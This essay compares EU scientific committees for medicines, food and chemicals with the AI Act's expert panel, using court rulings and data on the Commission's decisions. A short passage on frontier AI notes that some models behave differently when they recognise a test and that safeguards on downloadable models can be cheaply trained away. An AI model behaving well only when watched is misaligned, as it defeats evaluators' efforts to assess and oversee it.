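Lead chromates are yellow and red pigments that last well outdoors, so companies used them on steel bridges, cranes and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In 2013, the company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two of them for six uses. The Commission thought the risk was not adequately controlled, so it could authorise a use only if the benefits outweighed the risk and no suitable alternative existed.

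RAC and SEAC gave opinions on every use, and SEAC broadly accepted the company's case that it had no feasible alternatives. When the member states' committee discussed the application, two EU countries and Norway said that nobody there used lead chromates for yellow road markings. One of the two EU countries had banned this use 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the Commission's draft, three against, and two abstained.

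The Commission granted the authorisation in September 2016, on the condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough and sent ECHA evidence of this by June 2017. Sweden sued, and the General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that result in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The condition repeated the legal test that the Commission had to apply before authorising anything. By asking customers for the evidence afterwards, the Commission showed that it still didn't know whether alternatives existed. The Commission argued that nobody could remove all uncertainty. The court agreed that negligible doubts were acceptable, but only after the Commission had examined the question in detail.

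The Commission also said it had looked for alternatives that performed just as well as lead chromates and had found none. The court thought this further weakened the Commission's case, because the law is partly meant to replace dangerous substances, and companies might never replace them if every substitute had to be equally good in all respects.

The court was stricter with the Commission here than in *Pfizer*, even though SEAC agreed with the Commission. Sweden did not need to show that SEAC had made a scientific error. REACH requires the Commission to decide whether an alternative exists, so it could not leave that decision to a committee or to paint manufacturers.

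### Chromium trioxide: too broad an application

The European Parliament used the same argument against the Commission over chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that companies use for chrome plating and to protect aircraft parts. RAC found weaknesses in one application's evidence on workers' exposure. SEAC mostly accepted that alternatives were lacking, but the application covered such a wide range of products that SEAC couldn't rule out alternatives for some of them. The Commission authorised the uses in December 2020.

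On 20 April 2023, in case C-144/21, the Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish summary of the case, the Commission had weighed the benefits against an inadequate risk assessment and had deficient information about alternatives. The committees had flagged some of these gaps, so the Commission might have done better to pay more attention to their reservations, not just their conclusions.

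The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains what the Commission now expects of applicants. They must describe their uses precisely enough for someone to check for alternatives, so "various items" is too vague. They must also show why they need a particular level of performance, and their exposure data must represent all the sites the application covers. The Commission checked its other pending applications against the judgment and found 12 that did not meet its requirements.

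These rulings did not immediately take the substances off the market. Under REACH, a company that applied in time may keep selling or using a substance until the Commission decides, so if a court annuls an authorisation, the company can continue without its conditions. In the lead chromate case, the Court of Justice therefore kept the annulled decision in effect, including its limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. In the chromium case, it did so for only one year. The Commission missed that deadline, and from April 2024 companies could use chromium trioxide without the conditions in the annulled authorisation. In May 2025 the Commission still had not made a new decision.

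### The missing explanation in the AI rules

Under Article 16 of the AI panel's rules, the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents. Under Article 14, it must also give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for documents and the Office's decisions on them.

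The AI Office does not have to give reasons if it decides not to act on a qualified alert. Article 19 of the European Commission's regulation requires it only to "close" the alert. A Dutch official who asks the panel for help with a faulty chatbot is entitled to reasons if the request is refused, but a majority of the panel could warn of a catastrophic risk and receive no explanation. The regulation also does not require the AI Office to tell the AI Board, so the member states might not learn that the panel had sent a warning.

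There is a respectable argument that the general duty to give reasons could fill this gap, but no court has ruled on the question, so any answer is an inference from older cases. Article 19 describes the Office as taking a "decision" on each alert, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Pfizer* requires institutions that depart from a scientific opinion to examine the committee's reasoning carefully and impartially. Similarly, in competition law, the Commission may decline to pursue a company's complaint about a cartel but must explain why.

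The argument against court review is probably stronger. EU courts generally review only acts that change someone's legal position, and closing an alert doesn't. A company that complains about a cartel has procedural rights under competition law, while the AI panel is an advisory group with no legal personality. Unlike Pfizer, which sued because it had lost a market, an AI company that escapes an investigation has no reason to sue.

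Member states and the Parliament can sue without showing that a decision affects them personally, as Sweden and the Parliament did when they challenged the Commission's authorisations of chemicals. But AI companies do not need the Commission's authorisation to release a model, so when the AI Office ignores a warning, there may be no decision for a court to annul. Someone could instead sue the Commission for failing to act, as Aurelia has done over glyphosate, though the AI Office's broad discretion would make such a case difficult.

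The *Pfizer* test would be much more useful to AI companies. If the panel advised that a model posed no systemic risk and the Commission classified it as posing one anyway, the company could sue, and the judges would probably expect reasons at the same scientific level as the panel's. A company might also argue that the Commission should have consulted the panel before restricting its model, although the AI Act doesn't require this. In 2002 the court said that the institutions should normally consult the competent scientific committee unless they had an equivalent scientific basis. The AI Office would reply that its own specialists provide one, but in *Pfizer* the court refused to accept the analysis of national officials, which suggests this reply might not be enough.

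If the Commission does act on an alert, the titanium dioxide case is the more relevant warning. Suppose the panel reports that novices did much better at a dangerous laboratory task with a new model's help, but overlooks that the comparison group had no internet access. A Commission decision that copied the panel's reasoning could fail for the same reason as RAC's classification. The AI Office would need to check the experiment, even if 31 or more experts had endorsed the conclusion.

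The AI Office has only two weeks to process a complete alert, which leaves little time to explain why it closed one. A public explanation could also reveal trade secrets or let a company learn what investigators know. But the Office could explain its decision to the panel in confidence, since every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The Commission could make this a duty by copying the sentence it already uses in Article 16.

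The explanation would also have to be specific to be useful. The panel would learn almost nothing from "The Office does not consider the risk sufficiently concrete." If the Office instead wrote that the difference between the two groups disappeared once both could use a search engine, and attached the results, the panel could check the claim, repeat the test with more people and send a better alert.

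## How often has the Commission gone its own way?

On medicines, the Commission has almost always done what EMA's scientists recommended. On food, it has banned several substances after EFSA warned about them. It has also approved many genetically modified crops for import on EFSA's advice, but for years it made no decision on one that EFSA supported for cultivation. On chemicals, it seldom contradicts RAC and SEAC but often takes more than a year to act on their opinions.

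### What counts as a departure?

The Commission's clearest and rarest departure from a committee's advice is to decide the opposite. It can also send the opinion back with questions, adopt a narrower measure than the committee supported, or postpone the decision.

Outsiders can count the Commission's departures from scientific advice more easily when a committee recommends a specific decision. The CHMP recommends granting or refusing an authorisation, so anyone can compare its recommendation with the Commission's decision. An EFSA panel that finds a high risk to bees has not recommended a ban, so the Commission could respond with a ban or a partial restriction without contradicting it. Delay is hard to classify because the Commission may agree with the whole opinion and still leave workers handling a carcinogen for four years after the committees report.

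### Medicines

The best count for medicines covers the Commission's proposals only up to May 2001. Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, reported that none of these proposals had departed from the opinion of EMA's committee for human medicines, and they knew of no later departure.

The member states were just as compliant. Of 262 authorisation decisions, 253 went through a written procedure, in which a draft passed unless a government objected within 30 days. Officials met to discuss the other nine and approved them all, though five only by qualified majority.

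EMA now recommends around a hundred medicines a year, so a newer count would be useful. But a Commission decision that contradicted EMA's opinion would be hard to hide, because EMA publishes its opinions, the Commission publishes its decisions, and drug companies have to tell their shareholders when something goes wrong. The Commission hesitated in two recent cases, and both times it sent questions back to the CHMP.

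Translarna is a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. It had a conditional authorisation, which lets a company sell a medicine while gathering missing evidence and must be renewed every year. In January 2024 the CHMP confirmed its advice not to renew. The Commission decided not to adopt that advice and returned it to the committee in May, according to The Pharma Letter's *EC calls for CHMP to re-evaluate Translarna opinion* (2024). Shares in the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, rose by more than 21% in a day.

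EMA (2024) said the Commission wanted the committee to consider additional data from patients' everyday treatment. The agency also said it would take account of the *D&A Pharma* judgment on experts' conflicts of interest, delivered two months earlier. So the Commission had a scientific reason for returning the opinion and may also have had a legal one.

The CHMP reviewed the extra data, consulted a group of experts and again opposed renewal. The company asked for another re-examination, and EMA's *Translarna* reports that the committee still found the medicine's effectiveness unconfirmed. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, as the committee had recommended, but Translarna had stayed on the market for 14 months after the committee's January 2024 opinion.

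In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusing authorisation for lecanemab (Leqembi), a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo. The committee thought this difference was too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

The company then proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, who were at the greatest risk. Among the remaining patients on lecanemab, 8.9% had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% in the full group. In November the CHMP recommended approval for this narrower group, with several brain scans during treatment. The company and the committee had therefore narrowed the use of lecanemab before the Commission had to decide anything.

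The Commission normally has 67 days to turn such an opinion into a decision. Instead, it asked the CHMP to consider new safety information, as the manufacturers announced on 31 January 2025 (Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025)). BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called this "an uncommon move". The Commission also asked whether the safety conditions were worded clearly enough. The committee answered on 27 February that its opinion needed no change (EMA 2024, later updated). The Commission authorised the drug in April, five months after the opinion.

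In both cases the Commission asked the committee to reconsider its opinion and then accepted its answer. Such requests may become more common under the reform of medicines law, and a company or patient group that dislikes an opinion will have good reason to lobby the Commission to make one.

### Food

| Product | EFSA's advice | What the Commission did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM crops for import | Usually as safe as conventional crops | Authorised them after member states deadlocked |
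| GM maize 1507 for cultivation | Favourable, 2005 | Left the application undecided |
| Three neonicotinoid insecticides | High risks to bees, 2013 and 2018 | Restricted them in 2013 and banned outdoor use in 2018 |
| E171, a white food colour | No longer considered safe, 2021 | Banned it in food in 2022 |
| Bisphenol A, used in can linings and hard plastic | Safe daily intake cut by a factor of 20,000, 2023 | Banned it in materials that touch food, 2024 |

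When a company applies to sell a GM crop as food or animal feed, EFSA usually concludes that it is as safe as the conventional version. Member states then deadlock, and the Commission grants the authorisation. The Commission acknowledged in 2015 that this route, which legislators had meant as an exception, had become the norm. Between 2014 and 2019 the European Parliament passed 36 resolutions objecting to GM authorisations. Parliament has no veto in this procedure, and the Commission generally went ahead.

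The Commission has not always acted on EFSA's advice about growing GM crops in Europe. In 2005 EFSA gave a favourable opinion on cultivating maize 1507, which produces its own insecticide. The Commission delayed for so long that the developer, Pioneer, sued, and in 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, too few to block it under the weighted voting of the time. The health commissioner said the law now obliged the Commission to approve it, but the Commission did not. Member states voted again in 2017 and deadlocked again.

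EFSA had supported both kinds of application, so its advice can't explain why the Commission treated them differently. The reasons were probably economic and political. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, much of it genetically modified, and refusing it would have made meat more expensive. By contrast, few farmers were waiting to grow maize 1507, and most governments didn't want it grown in their countries.

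Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through the whole plant, including its pollen and nectar. In January 2013 EFSA identified high risks to bees from three of them: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. The appeal committee split, with 15 states in favour of restrictions, eight against and four abstaining. The Commission still restricted their use on crops that attract bees. EFSA confirmed risks from most outdoor uses in February 2018, and two months later a qualified majority of states supported a ban on all use outside greenhouses.

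Governments were less willing to follow EFSA on how to test other pesticides. In 2013 EFSA wrote guidance on assessing risks to bees, but for years the member states did not endorse it in full. The campaign group Pollinis asked to see the governments' positions, and the Commission refused, citing the confidentiality of committee proceedings. The General Court ruled in 2022 that a committee's rules of procedure can't override the EU's law on access to documents. Blocking a test method can matter more than rejecting a single opinion, because it affects every pesticide that EFSA assesses afterwards.

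E171 is titanium dioxide, which makes sweets and icing whiter. In 2021 EFSA said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it couldn't rule out damage to DNA. The Commission and the member states agreed on a ban within months. France had already banned it in food, other colours were available, and few people outside the industry would miss it. The pigment is still in many pills. EMA warned that replacing it in thousands of medicines could cause shortages, and the Commission left it on the list of colours permitted in medicines while EMA studied alternatives.

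### When the agencies disagree with each other

Bisphenol A can leak into food from the lining of a can. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary safe limit of 4,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, mainly because of effects on the immune system in mice, and concluded that most Europeans were exposed to more than that.

Two other public bodies disagreed with EFSA. EMA, which has an interest because some medicines and their packaging contain bisphenol A, did not accept that changes in certain immune cells showed that people would become ill. Germany's BfR proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. EU law requires EFSA either to resolve such a disagreement or to publish a joint document explaining it. EFSA published joint documents with both bodies, and all three kept their positions.

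The Commission then had to choose between scientific opinions, and it chose the stricter one. In December 2024 it banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, with transition periods of 18 months to three years. It could easily defend this choice because EFSA is the competent agency for food, the EU had already classified bisphenol A as toxic to reproduction, and member states supported the ban. EFSA's limit was also so low that a rule allowing tiny amounts to leak from a can would have been difficult to enforce. But the Commission didn't have to decide whether 0.2 nanograms was exactly the right limit, so we can't infer from the ban how much it trusted EFSA's calculation.

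At the end of 2025 the EU adopted a group of laws called "one substance, one assessment", meant to make such disagreements less common. The Commission had planned them since 2020, before the dispute over bisphenol A. They require the agencies to share their chemicals data through a common platform run by ECHA and to cooperate more closely on methods. They also move some assessments from Commission committees and consultants to the agencies.

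The platform should help when one agency has a study that another has never seen. It would have done little to resolve the dispute over bisphenol A, because EFSA, EMA and BfR mostly disagreed about what counts as harm. That is partly a question of how cautious to be, which also divided people over aspartame. Closer cooperation on methods might settle some of these arguments earlier, but it could also produce an apparently united opinion that makes it harder for the Commission and the public to see that competent scientists disagree.

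### Chemicals: agreement and delay

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (October 2024) states that, under the Commission's internal guidelines, officials should in principle follow RAC and SEAC when deciding on applications to use very dangerous chemicals. The Ombudsman understood that officials had never relied on other evidence to depart from an opinion.

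However, the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft a decision after the committees reported, though REACH allows it three. ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, notes that RAC and SEAC have only ten months to prepare their draft opinions, which includes analysing the application and holding a public consultation.

By February 2024 the Commission had completed 38 authorisation procedures within 12 months of receiving the opinions. Another 151 had taken longer, up to 54 months, and 31 were still unfinished after more than 18 months. In the meantime, companies that had applied in time could keep using the substances, as with chromium trioxide.

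The Commission blamed the delays on the large number of applications, court rulings that forced it to reassess pending files, and long discussions with member states. It also acknowledged that its industry and environment departments must agree on each draft, and that its attempts to speed this up had worked only for uncontroversial files. The Ombudsman replied that internal organisation doesn't excuse missing a legal deadline, and that a company with weak evidence should get a refusal rather than more time.

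In reply, the Commission said it couldn't easily refuse more applications because RAC and SEAC had supported almost all of them. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* recorded in June 2025 that the Commission feared companies would sue if it rejected an application the scientists had endorsed. A positive opinion can therefore constrain the Commission even though it isn't binding. This is less reassuring if the committees rarely give negative opinions, and ECHA recorded in a 2017 report to its management board an impression that a negative opinion was impossible or highly unlikely.

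Governments also affect the result before they vote. The Commission told the Ombudsman that member states' positions and the likelihood of a qualified majority were key to how it rewrote its drafts, and that it "in principle avoids proceeding to votes" without assurance of enough support (Euronews' *EU Ombudsman blasts Commission over chemicals safety* (2024)). So when a committee of officials approves a draft that matches the scientific opinion, the vote may not show the months of bargaining that came before it.

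The Commission has refused some authorisations outright. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) lists a 2022 refusal for lead chromate pigments that the Commission had authorised in 2016. The refusal formally reversed a result that the scientists had accepted, but it came only after Sweden had won in court.

The list also shows why counting refusals can mislead. For DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic, it records three authorisations and no refusals, but five companies withdrew their applications. The list doesn't give their reasons. A company might withdraw because it has found a substitute, has closed a factory or expects a refusal.

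Restrictions also take a long time to adopt after the committees report. For example, Germany proposed restricting PFHxA, one of the PFAS or "forever chemicals", which break down extremely slowly, in 2019. RAC and SEAC had finished by the end of 2021, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2024. Germany had proposed a general ban with exceptions, but the Commission banned only certain uses, such as in rain jackets, pizza boxes and some firefighting foams.

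The Commission can defend this substantial narrowing, because a restriction has to weigh health against cost and the availability of alternatives. But a simple count would miss it, recording only that the committees supported a restriction and the Commission adopted one.

### The universal PFAS restriction

The EU is now trying to restrict PFAS as a group. Around 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make or use more than 1,400, in products from ski wax to medical devices. Research has linked exposure to cancer and reduced fertility. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average, and manufacturers often replace it with another.

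Five countries announced the proposal to restrict PFAS in July 2021 and submitted it in 2023. RAC's final opinion, adopted on 2 March 2026, found existing rules insufficient and supported EU-wide action, with plans to limit emissions wherever the law allows exceptions (CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026)). SEAC's draft opinion that month also supported a restriction, with exceptions where a use has no alternative yet and the costs and benefits justify them.

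SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the process formally began (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026)). In March, it could not judge whether a ban would be proportionate in some sectors because the evaluation of those uses had not progressed far enough (Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026)). If such gaps remain, the Commission will have to decide on those sectors with less expert advice.

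The Commission must now draft the restriction and put it to the member states. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that the new legislation was due in early 2027. The Commission might have a draft by then, but a finished law would be surprising given its past record.

The auditors want the Commission to speed up the procedure by 2027 without prejudging the result. They also found that nobody had started a new EU restriction procedure for any PFAS since the universal proposal. A broad proposal can therefore delay narrower ones that might have passed sooner. Some countries have introduced their own stricter rules rather than wait.

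The EU already limits PFAS in food and drinking water, and the auditors describe these limits as a compromise between protecting health and maintaining supplies. EFSA can say how much PFAS is tolerable, but a limit set at that level might take a lot of fish or eggs off the market. A limit looser than the science alone would suggest therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Commission ignored EFSA's advice.

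### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Suppose the Commission follows 97 of 100 opinions, and 90 of those concern products that nobody objects to. It would have made those 90 decisions without the advice. The three departures then all come from the ten disputed cases, so the Commission departed from the advice in 30% of the cases where the advice could have made a difference.

A committee may also adjust its advice to what it thinks the Commission and governments will accept. Gehring and Krapohl thought something like this happened at EMA, but in a healthy way. They compared the Commission's power of intervention to a fire alarm that a company or an outvoted expert could set off. In their view, the committee knew this and so wrote opinions too well argued to overturn. By the end of 2002 it had adopted only 23 of 242 published opinions by majority vote. Gehring and Krapohl took this as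 a sign that members were persuading one another, because people bargaining for their governments would have outvoted the minority more often.

The same figures could also reflect a wish to avoid conflict. Members who expect to work together for years may avoid votes to stay on good terms, and a committee that wants to keep its influence may avoid opinions that would provoke a dispute. Gehring and Krapohl also point out that a manufacturer can challenge a refusal in court, while patients and doctors find it very hard to challenge an approval. An EMA committee worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to be careful when it recommends refusing a medicine than when it recommends approving one.

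The Commission also decides what to ask. Its questions on lecanemab concerned new safety data and the wording of the conditions. It did not ask the CHMP to reconsider whether a difference of about half a point on the dementia scale was worth the risk, although the committee had changed its answer on that within four months. The CHMP's reply that its opinion "does not need to be updated" therefore addressed only a fairly narrow point.

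Cases in which the Commission seems to have wanted a different outcome are better evidence. With Translarna, it declined to adopt the first opinion, asked for another, received the same answer and gave in. We don't know what officials would have done without the CHMP, but they could have renewed the authorisation a year earlier if its advice had not mattered. In the 23 split votes, the Commission could also have used an expert's dissent as an excuse to depart from the committee's opinion, but Gehring and Krapohl found no sign that it ever did.

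The neonicotinoid case is harder to interpret. The Commission imposed restrictions that many governments opposed, and EFSA's findings gave it grounds to do so. But beekeepers and campaigners had been pressing for action for years, and some countries had already restricted the insecticides. EFSA may have changed the Commission's mind, or given it a justification for restrictions it already wanted.

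### Where opinions have constrained the Commission most

The CHMP has had the most influence over the Commission, and Gehring and Krapohl offer several reasons. A company applies to EMA directly, so the Commission can't avoid the committee or choose a friendlier one. By law, everyone must judge a medicine on its safety, efficacy and quality, not on the health of the drug industry or the cost to hospitals, so officials would have no legal argument for refusing a medicine that meets those criteria just to save money.

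The Commission also had no scientific staff of its own to check EMA's opinions. If it had scientific doubts, it had to send the file back to EMA. The governments were in a similar position, because their own medicines regulators had helped write the opinions.

EFSA's advice on GM maize had less effect because governments had objections that a safety assessment couldn't resolve. Some disliked GM farming altogether. The Commission could also easily wait, since the delay didn't leave patients without treatment or shops without food. With chemicals, waiting was even easier because the companies could carry on as before. A committee seems to constrain the Commission most when delay hurts somebody powerful who can sue over a badly reasoned decision.

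Clear advice also makes it harder for the Commission to go its own way. The Commission can only accept or reject a recommendation to refuse a medicine. It had much more discretion on glyphosate, because EFSA had not said how long a renewal should last.

Gehring and Krapohl think EMA's committee would have been weaker with independent scientists as members, as the European Parliament originally wanted. Their argument raises a difficulty for the AI panel. An average application ran to about 250,000 pages, which no individual could check without a national regulator's staff. Independent members would have had to rely on their own institutes, which drug companies might fund, or on a much larger EMA.

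The AI panel consists of independent individuals, and it also lacks most of the CHMP's other advantages. Companies don't apply to it before releasing a model, the AI Office has its own technical staff, and closing an alert doesn't stop a company from selling its model. The panel's influence will also be harder to measure because its alerts may stay secret. Gehring and Krapohl could compare EMA's opinions with the Commission's decisions because both were public.

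## Does the comparison hold for frontier AI?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, differs from medicines and pesticides in ways that matter for expert committees. Companies can release a model without anyone's approval. The tests are new, the product keeps changing, and a few companies, mostly outside Europe, hold most of the evidence. The agencies have faced milder versions of these problems, so some of their methods carry over better than others.

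### No approval, so no file

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, points out that reviewing a medicine before sale makes the manufacturer prove it is safe, so the public and regulators don't have to discover any harm afterwards. The review also gives the scientists a dossier, a question and a deadline.

The AI panel has no such file, because companies don't need permission to release a model. As a result, a model with inconclusive safety tests stays on sale unless the Commission can make a case against it, whereas a drug with inconclusive trials normally stays off the market.

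Restrictions on chemicals are a closer match, because the authorities must justify restricting a substance that is already on sale. RAC and SEAC have worked this way for years, so a committee can be useful without an approval system, though the PFAS restrictions show how slow the process can be. Both committees also start from a full written proposal. The AI panel would have something similar if the AI Office asked it to review the safety test report that a company submits for each major model.

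### Can a committee judge tests that nobody has agreed on?

Toxicologists have international guidelines on how to run a rat study. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI evaluators had nothing comparable for general-purpose models, although the AI Act already required companies to test them. Rewording the questions or changing the structure of a test could alter the results substantially. On one set of difficult science questions, results varied even when researchers repeated the same test ten times.

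A precise test can also fail to measure the danger. Meta tested whether Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, would comply with harmful requests. Paskov and colleagues thought Meta's result revealed little about the real-world risk, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Tests also become less informative once their questions leak into training data, because a high score may then only show that the model has seen the answers.

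Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem toxicologists don't have with rats. It affects tests for loss of control more than tests of knowledge. A model may behave well in a simulated office only because it recognised the simulation, but correct answers to hard virology questions show knowledge of virology even if the model recognised the test.

The agencies' committees don't always have settled methods either, as the disputes over aspartame and glyphosate showed. Working out methods is part of a scientific committee's job, and the AI Act gives the panel this task. Paskov and colleagues proposed a task force of independent researchers to write and update standards for AI tests, and suggested the panel as one possible home for it. They said the standards should ensure that a test measures what it is meant to measure, predicts behaviour outside the test, gives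 consistent results and is easy for other organisations to run. They also warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field.

Better-designed tests are a good way to assess what a model can do, but they won't help much in assessing the risk of loss of control if the model can still recognise them. Evaluators would also need to study records of how the model behaves in ordinary work, and for unreleased models only the company has those records.

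### What EMA did during Covid-19

The CHMP usually spends about a year assessing one medicine. AI companies may release several models in that time, so an opinion that took as long would often describe a model the company had already replaced.

EMA was much faster during the pandemic. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Time of COVID-19 vaccines authorisation in the EU* (2023) reports 21 days from application to authorisation for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 36 for Moderna's, 17 for AstraZeneca's and 23 for Janssen's. The standard timetable allows 210 days for the scientific assessment alone.

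These figures leave out work that EMA's experts did before the companies applied. In a rolling review, experts assess each batch of data as it arrives, while the trials are still running. *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* dates the start of the Pfizer-BioNTech review to 5 October 2020. When the company applied about eight weeks later, EMA (2020) said it could reach an opinion within weeks only because it had already reviewed some of the data. The Commission authorised the vaccine on 21 December, so the whole process took 11 weeks, which is still very quick for a committee whose members come from some 30 countries.

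EMA also set up a task force of its own staff and national experts in March 2020 to advise developers at an early stage. According to *COVID-19 Lessons learned*, a joint review by EMA and the heads of the national medicines authorities (HMA), this cut the time for formal scientific advice from the usual 40–70 days to at most 20, and the review of companies' plans for studies in children from 120 days to 20.

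A 2022 law made the group permanent as the Emergency Task Force. According to EMA's *Emergency Task Force (ETF)*, an EMA representative leads it jointly with the chair or co-chair of the CHMP, so it stays in close contact with the committee that will later judge the medicine. It can also recommend how to use a medicine before it is authorised. During the pandemic, for instance, it reviewed the evidence on treating Covid-19 with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and agreed an EU-level scientific position. The AI panel is in a similar situation when the AI Office wants quick advice on a subject for which there is no application.

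The pace strained national assessors, who had to handle several urgent procedures at once. HMA and EMA report that the workload also affected scientific advice on other medicines. Some companies asked for a review too early and then couldn't supply the key data, so assessors spent time on applications that did not progress. The review recommends stricter criteria for selecting products for rolling review. Euronews (2024) reported that EMA promised to revisit those criteria after EU auditors had examined its response to the pandemic.

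The AI Office would find it hard to get early data the way EMA did. Vaccine makers shared theirs because they wanted approval sooner, whereas an AI company gains little by showing regulators unfinished work. The Commission can demand documents, but a company answering a legal request will probably hand over less than the vaccine makers did.

The other difficulty is sustaining emergency speed. EMA received 13 initial applications for Covid-19 medicines and vaccines in more than three years, and it could borrow assessors already employed by national authorities. A panel that tried to follow every important AI release would have to work at emergency speed all the time, with part-time members and no similar reserve of assessors.

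Reviewing a new model would be easier because reviewers who know the company's previous model can concentrate on what has changed, and evaluators can rerun many tests automatically. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. That could be well before release, so the AI Office could start asking for data then.

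### Watching a product that changes

A pill contains the same molecule in December as it did in March. An AI company can update a model in between, connect it to a bank's computer systems or let it run for days without supervision. Tests from March may then be a poor guide to the risks in December.

Medicines don't change in this way, but regulators learn more about them over time. A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000. EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, therefore keeps assessing medicines after they go on sale. Reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and companies go into a database called EudraVigilance. Staff search it for unusual patterns, known as signals, and the PRAC assesses those that seem real.

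In 2025 the database received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines already in use, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. The PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA's checks and 27 from the member states'. So the committee's experts see only a tiny part of the material, after others have done most of the sorting.

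The results are often modest. Citeline, a news service for the drug industry, reported that the PRAC made 453 recommendations in its first six years, from 2012, and that just over half were for changes to a medicine's label. But the system detected the rare and dangerous blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine soon after people began to receive it. During the pandemic, EMA also required vaccine companies to send monthly safety summaries.

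This approach could suit AI better than the original approval, because it assumes the first assessment was incomplete. EMA also assesses a new use of an existing medicine separately, and the AI Office could treat a major update or a powerful new tool the same way. The company would then repeat only the tests that the change might affect.

The AI Act requires the companies to report serious incidents, whereas the PRAC hears from many more people. HMA and EMA call voluntary reports the main pillar of the system for detecting new risks, and many of these reports come from patients and doctors with no reason to protect the manufacturer. For AI, the equivalent would be reports from business customers, security researchers and victims such as Hugging Face.

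Monitoring won't work for every kind of harm. Patients have a reason to report a rash, but people who use a model to design a weapon will keep quiet. The PRAC can learn from the first few blood clots, but the first pandemic that a model helps to start could already be a catastrophe. Withdrawal is also less reliable for AI, because a developer can't retrieve copies of a model that people have downloaded, whereas a pharmacy can send back its remaining pills. Monitoring is more promising for hacking, manipulation and lesser losses of control, where companies can learn from one incident in time to prevent a worse one.

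### Who has the evidence and the expertise?

Drug companies also run their own trials and know their products better than any regulator does. Many of the largest are American or Swiss. The EU can deal with them on fairly equal terms because it has hospitals, universities and national authorities where many people know how to assess a medicine. Far fewer people know how to assess the most advanced AI models, and many of these experts work for the companies that make the models.

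Even a strong regulator can rely too much on industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives an example in *Safe before sale* (2023) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. The institute argued that AI oversight would need independent experts in universities and government to avoid the same reliance on industry.

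The AI Office is considering one way to combine independence with inside knowledge. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, planned for January 2027. In these evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, outside evaluators would have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators with access to unreleased models and logs of their everyday use could also look for behaviour that doesn't appear in official tests.

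The AI Office has left the hard questions for the workshop, including what evaluators could publish, on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings, and who should decide whether an evaluator is qualified. It also asks about cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators, presumably because someone who spends a year among a company's staff may start to see things their way. A company might also refuse to take part. Article 92 covers access to the model, but it may not require a company to give outsiders months of access to its staff.

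The EU's experience in the pandemic suggests that such arrangements should be made early. EU regulators wanted data from ordinary hospitals on how well the vaccines worked, but European studies often finished later than American and Israeli ones. According to HMA and EMA, this was because the EU settled the contracts, methods and access to data only after the pandemic had begun. The AI Office would face similar delays if it began negotiating evaluators' access only after a model had escaped.

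### Proposals for an AI agency

The European Parliament called for a European agency for AI in 2017 and again in 2019, but the Commission left it out when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, still thought the EU might well have one within ten years. It could act as a coordinator, an analyst, a developer or an investigator, or combine these roles. Stix also warned that new institutions are difficult to change and limit what governments can do later. If that is right, the present arrangement, with a panel inside the Commission, may last longer than its creators intended.

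The Ada Lovelace Institute set out in detail how a licensing system might work. After interviewing 20 experts, it based the system on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. Developers would have to tell regulators about large training runs in advance. Before release, independent auditors would examine the model, and the developer would have to pass an "approval gate" by showing that the model was safe. Depending on the country, some high-risk uses would need a second approval.

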